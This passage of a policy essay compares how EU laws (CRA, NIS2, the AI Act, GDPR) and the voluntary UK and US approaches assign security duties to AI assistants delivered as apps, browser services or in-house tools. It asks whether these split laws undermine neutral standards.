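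Neither result is quite right, because some silent tablets may be switched off in a drawer while others may have been stolen. The organisation should report silent tablets separately and limit how long a tablet may stay silent. Missing evidence is a smaller problem in the company's own cloud, where every server should be able to report. If an employer blocks outgoing connections from its own server, the company may receive no evidence, so the employer would have to run the checks itself.

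### Voluntary approaches in the UK and the US

The UK's Code of Practice for AI security is voluntary, and the government plans to align it with ETSI's European Standard. A British supplier can apply the same text to an app, a server program and a cloud service without first working out which law applies, but it can also ignore it. Britain also has separate binding rules for connected consumer products and for essential services, so its law is still partly split.

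In the United States, NIST's planned AI overlays will be optional too, but federal agencies can use contracts to require suppliers to meet controls from NIST's general catalogue. A supplier's contractual duties therefore depend largely on its customers, and a company that sells only to private firms may have none of these. Neither approach exempts a company from EU law if it sells its product in the EU.

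### Do split laws undo neutral standards?

Critics could fairly object that the EU's laws set different duties for systems that standards bodies have worked hard to cover with the same requirements. A company can avoid the CRA's five-year duty to provide updates by moving its assistant from an app to a browser, which takes it outside the CRA, although the assistant's users face many of the same dangers. A company that offers both versions has to keep separate records and may have to report the same attack to different authorities under different rules.

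Dividing the rules also affects how the AI Act classifies risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify products. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they argue that the Act relies too much on assessment procedures from other product laws, so its risk classes do not adequately reflect the risks of AI. For example, an AI safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if that product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Lawmakers may have written that requirement with mechanical or electrical dangers in mind.

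The best reply is that authorities cannot inspect a product and a service in the same way. The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce the CRA. They can buy a tablet app, test it and order the company to withdraw it. Old copies may stay in use for years, so it makes sense to require a fixed period of updates. A test of a cloud service shows only how it behaved that day. Its security also depends on things a customer cannot examine, such as which employees can read the prompts and how quickly someone responds to an alarm. Authorities can check these better by supervising the organisation, as they do under NIS2. An in-house tool has no seller for a product authority to pursue.

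This reply justifies different inspections and evidence, but not having no duty at all. The company with 30 employees should not fall outside both cybersecurity laws just because its customers use a browser. Article 15 largely provides the missing duty for recruitment software, but it probably does not apply to the law firm's assistant, which leaves mainly the GDPR, contracts and the lawyers' own duty of confidentiality.

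The EU could reduce the duplication without merging the laws by letting companies use the same technical evidence for several of them. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws listed in the AI Act's first annex. That annex lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but not the CRA or NIS2.
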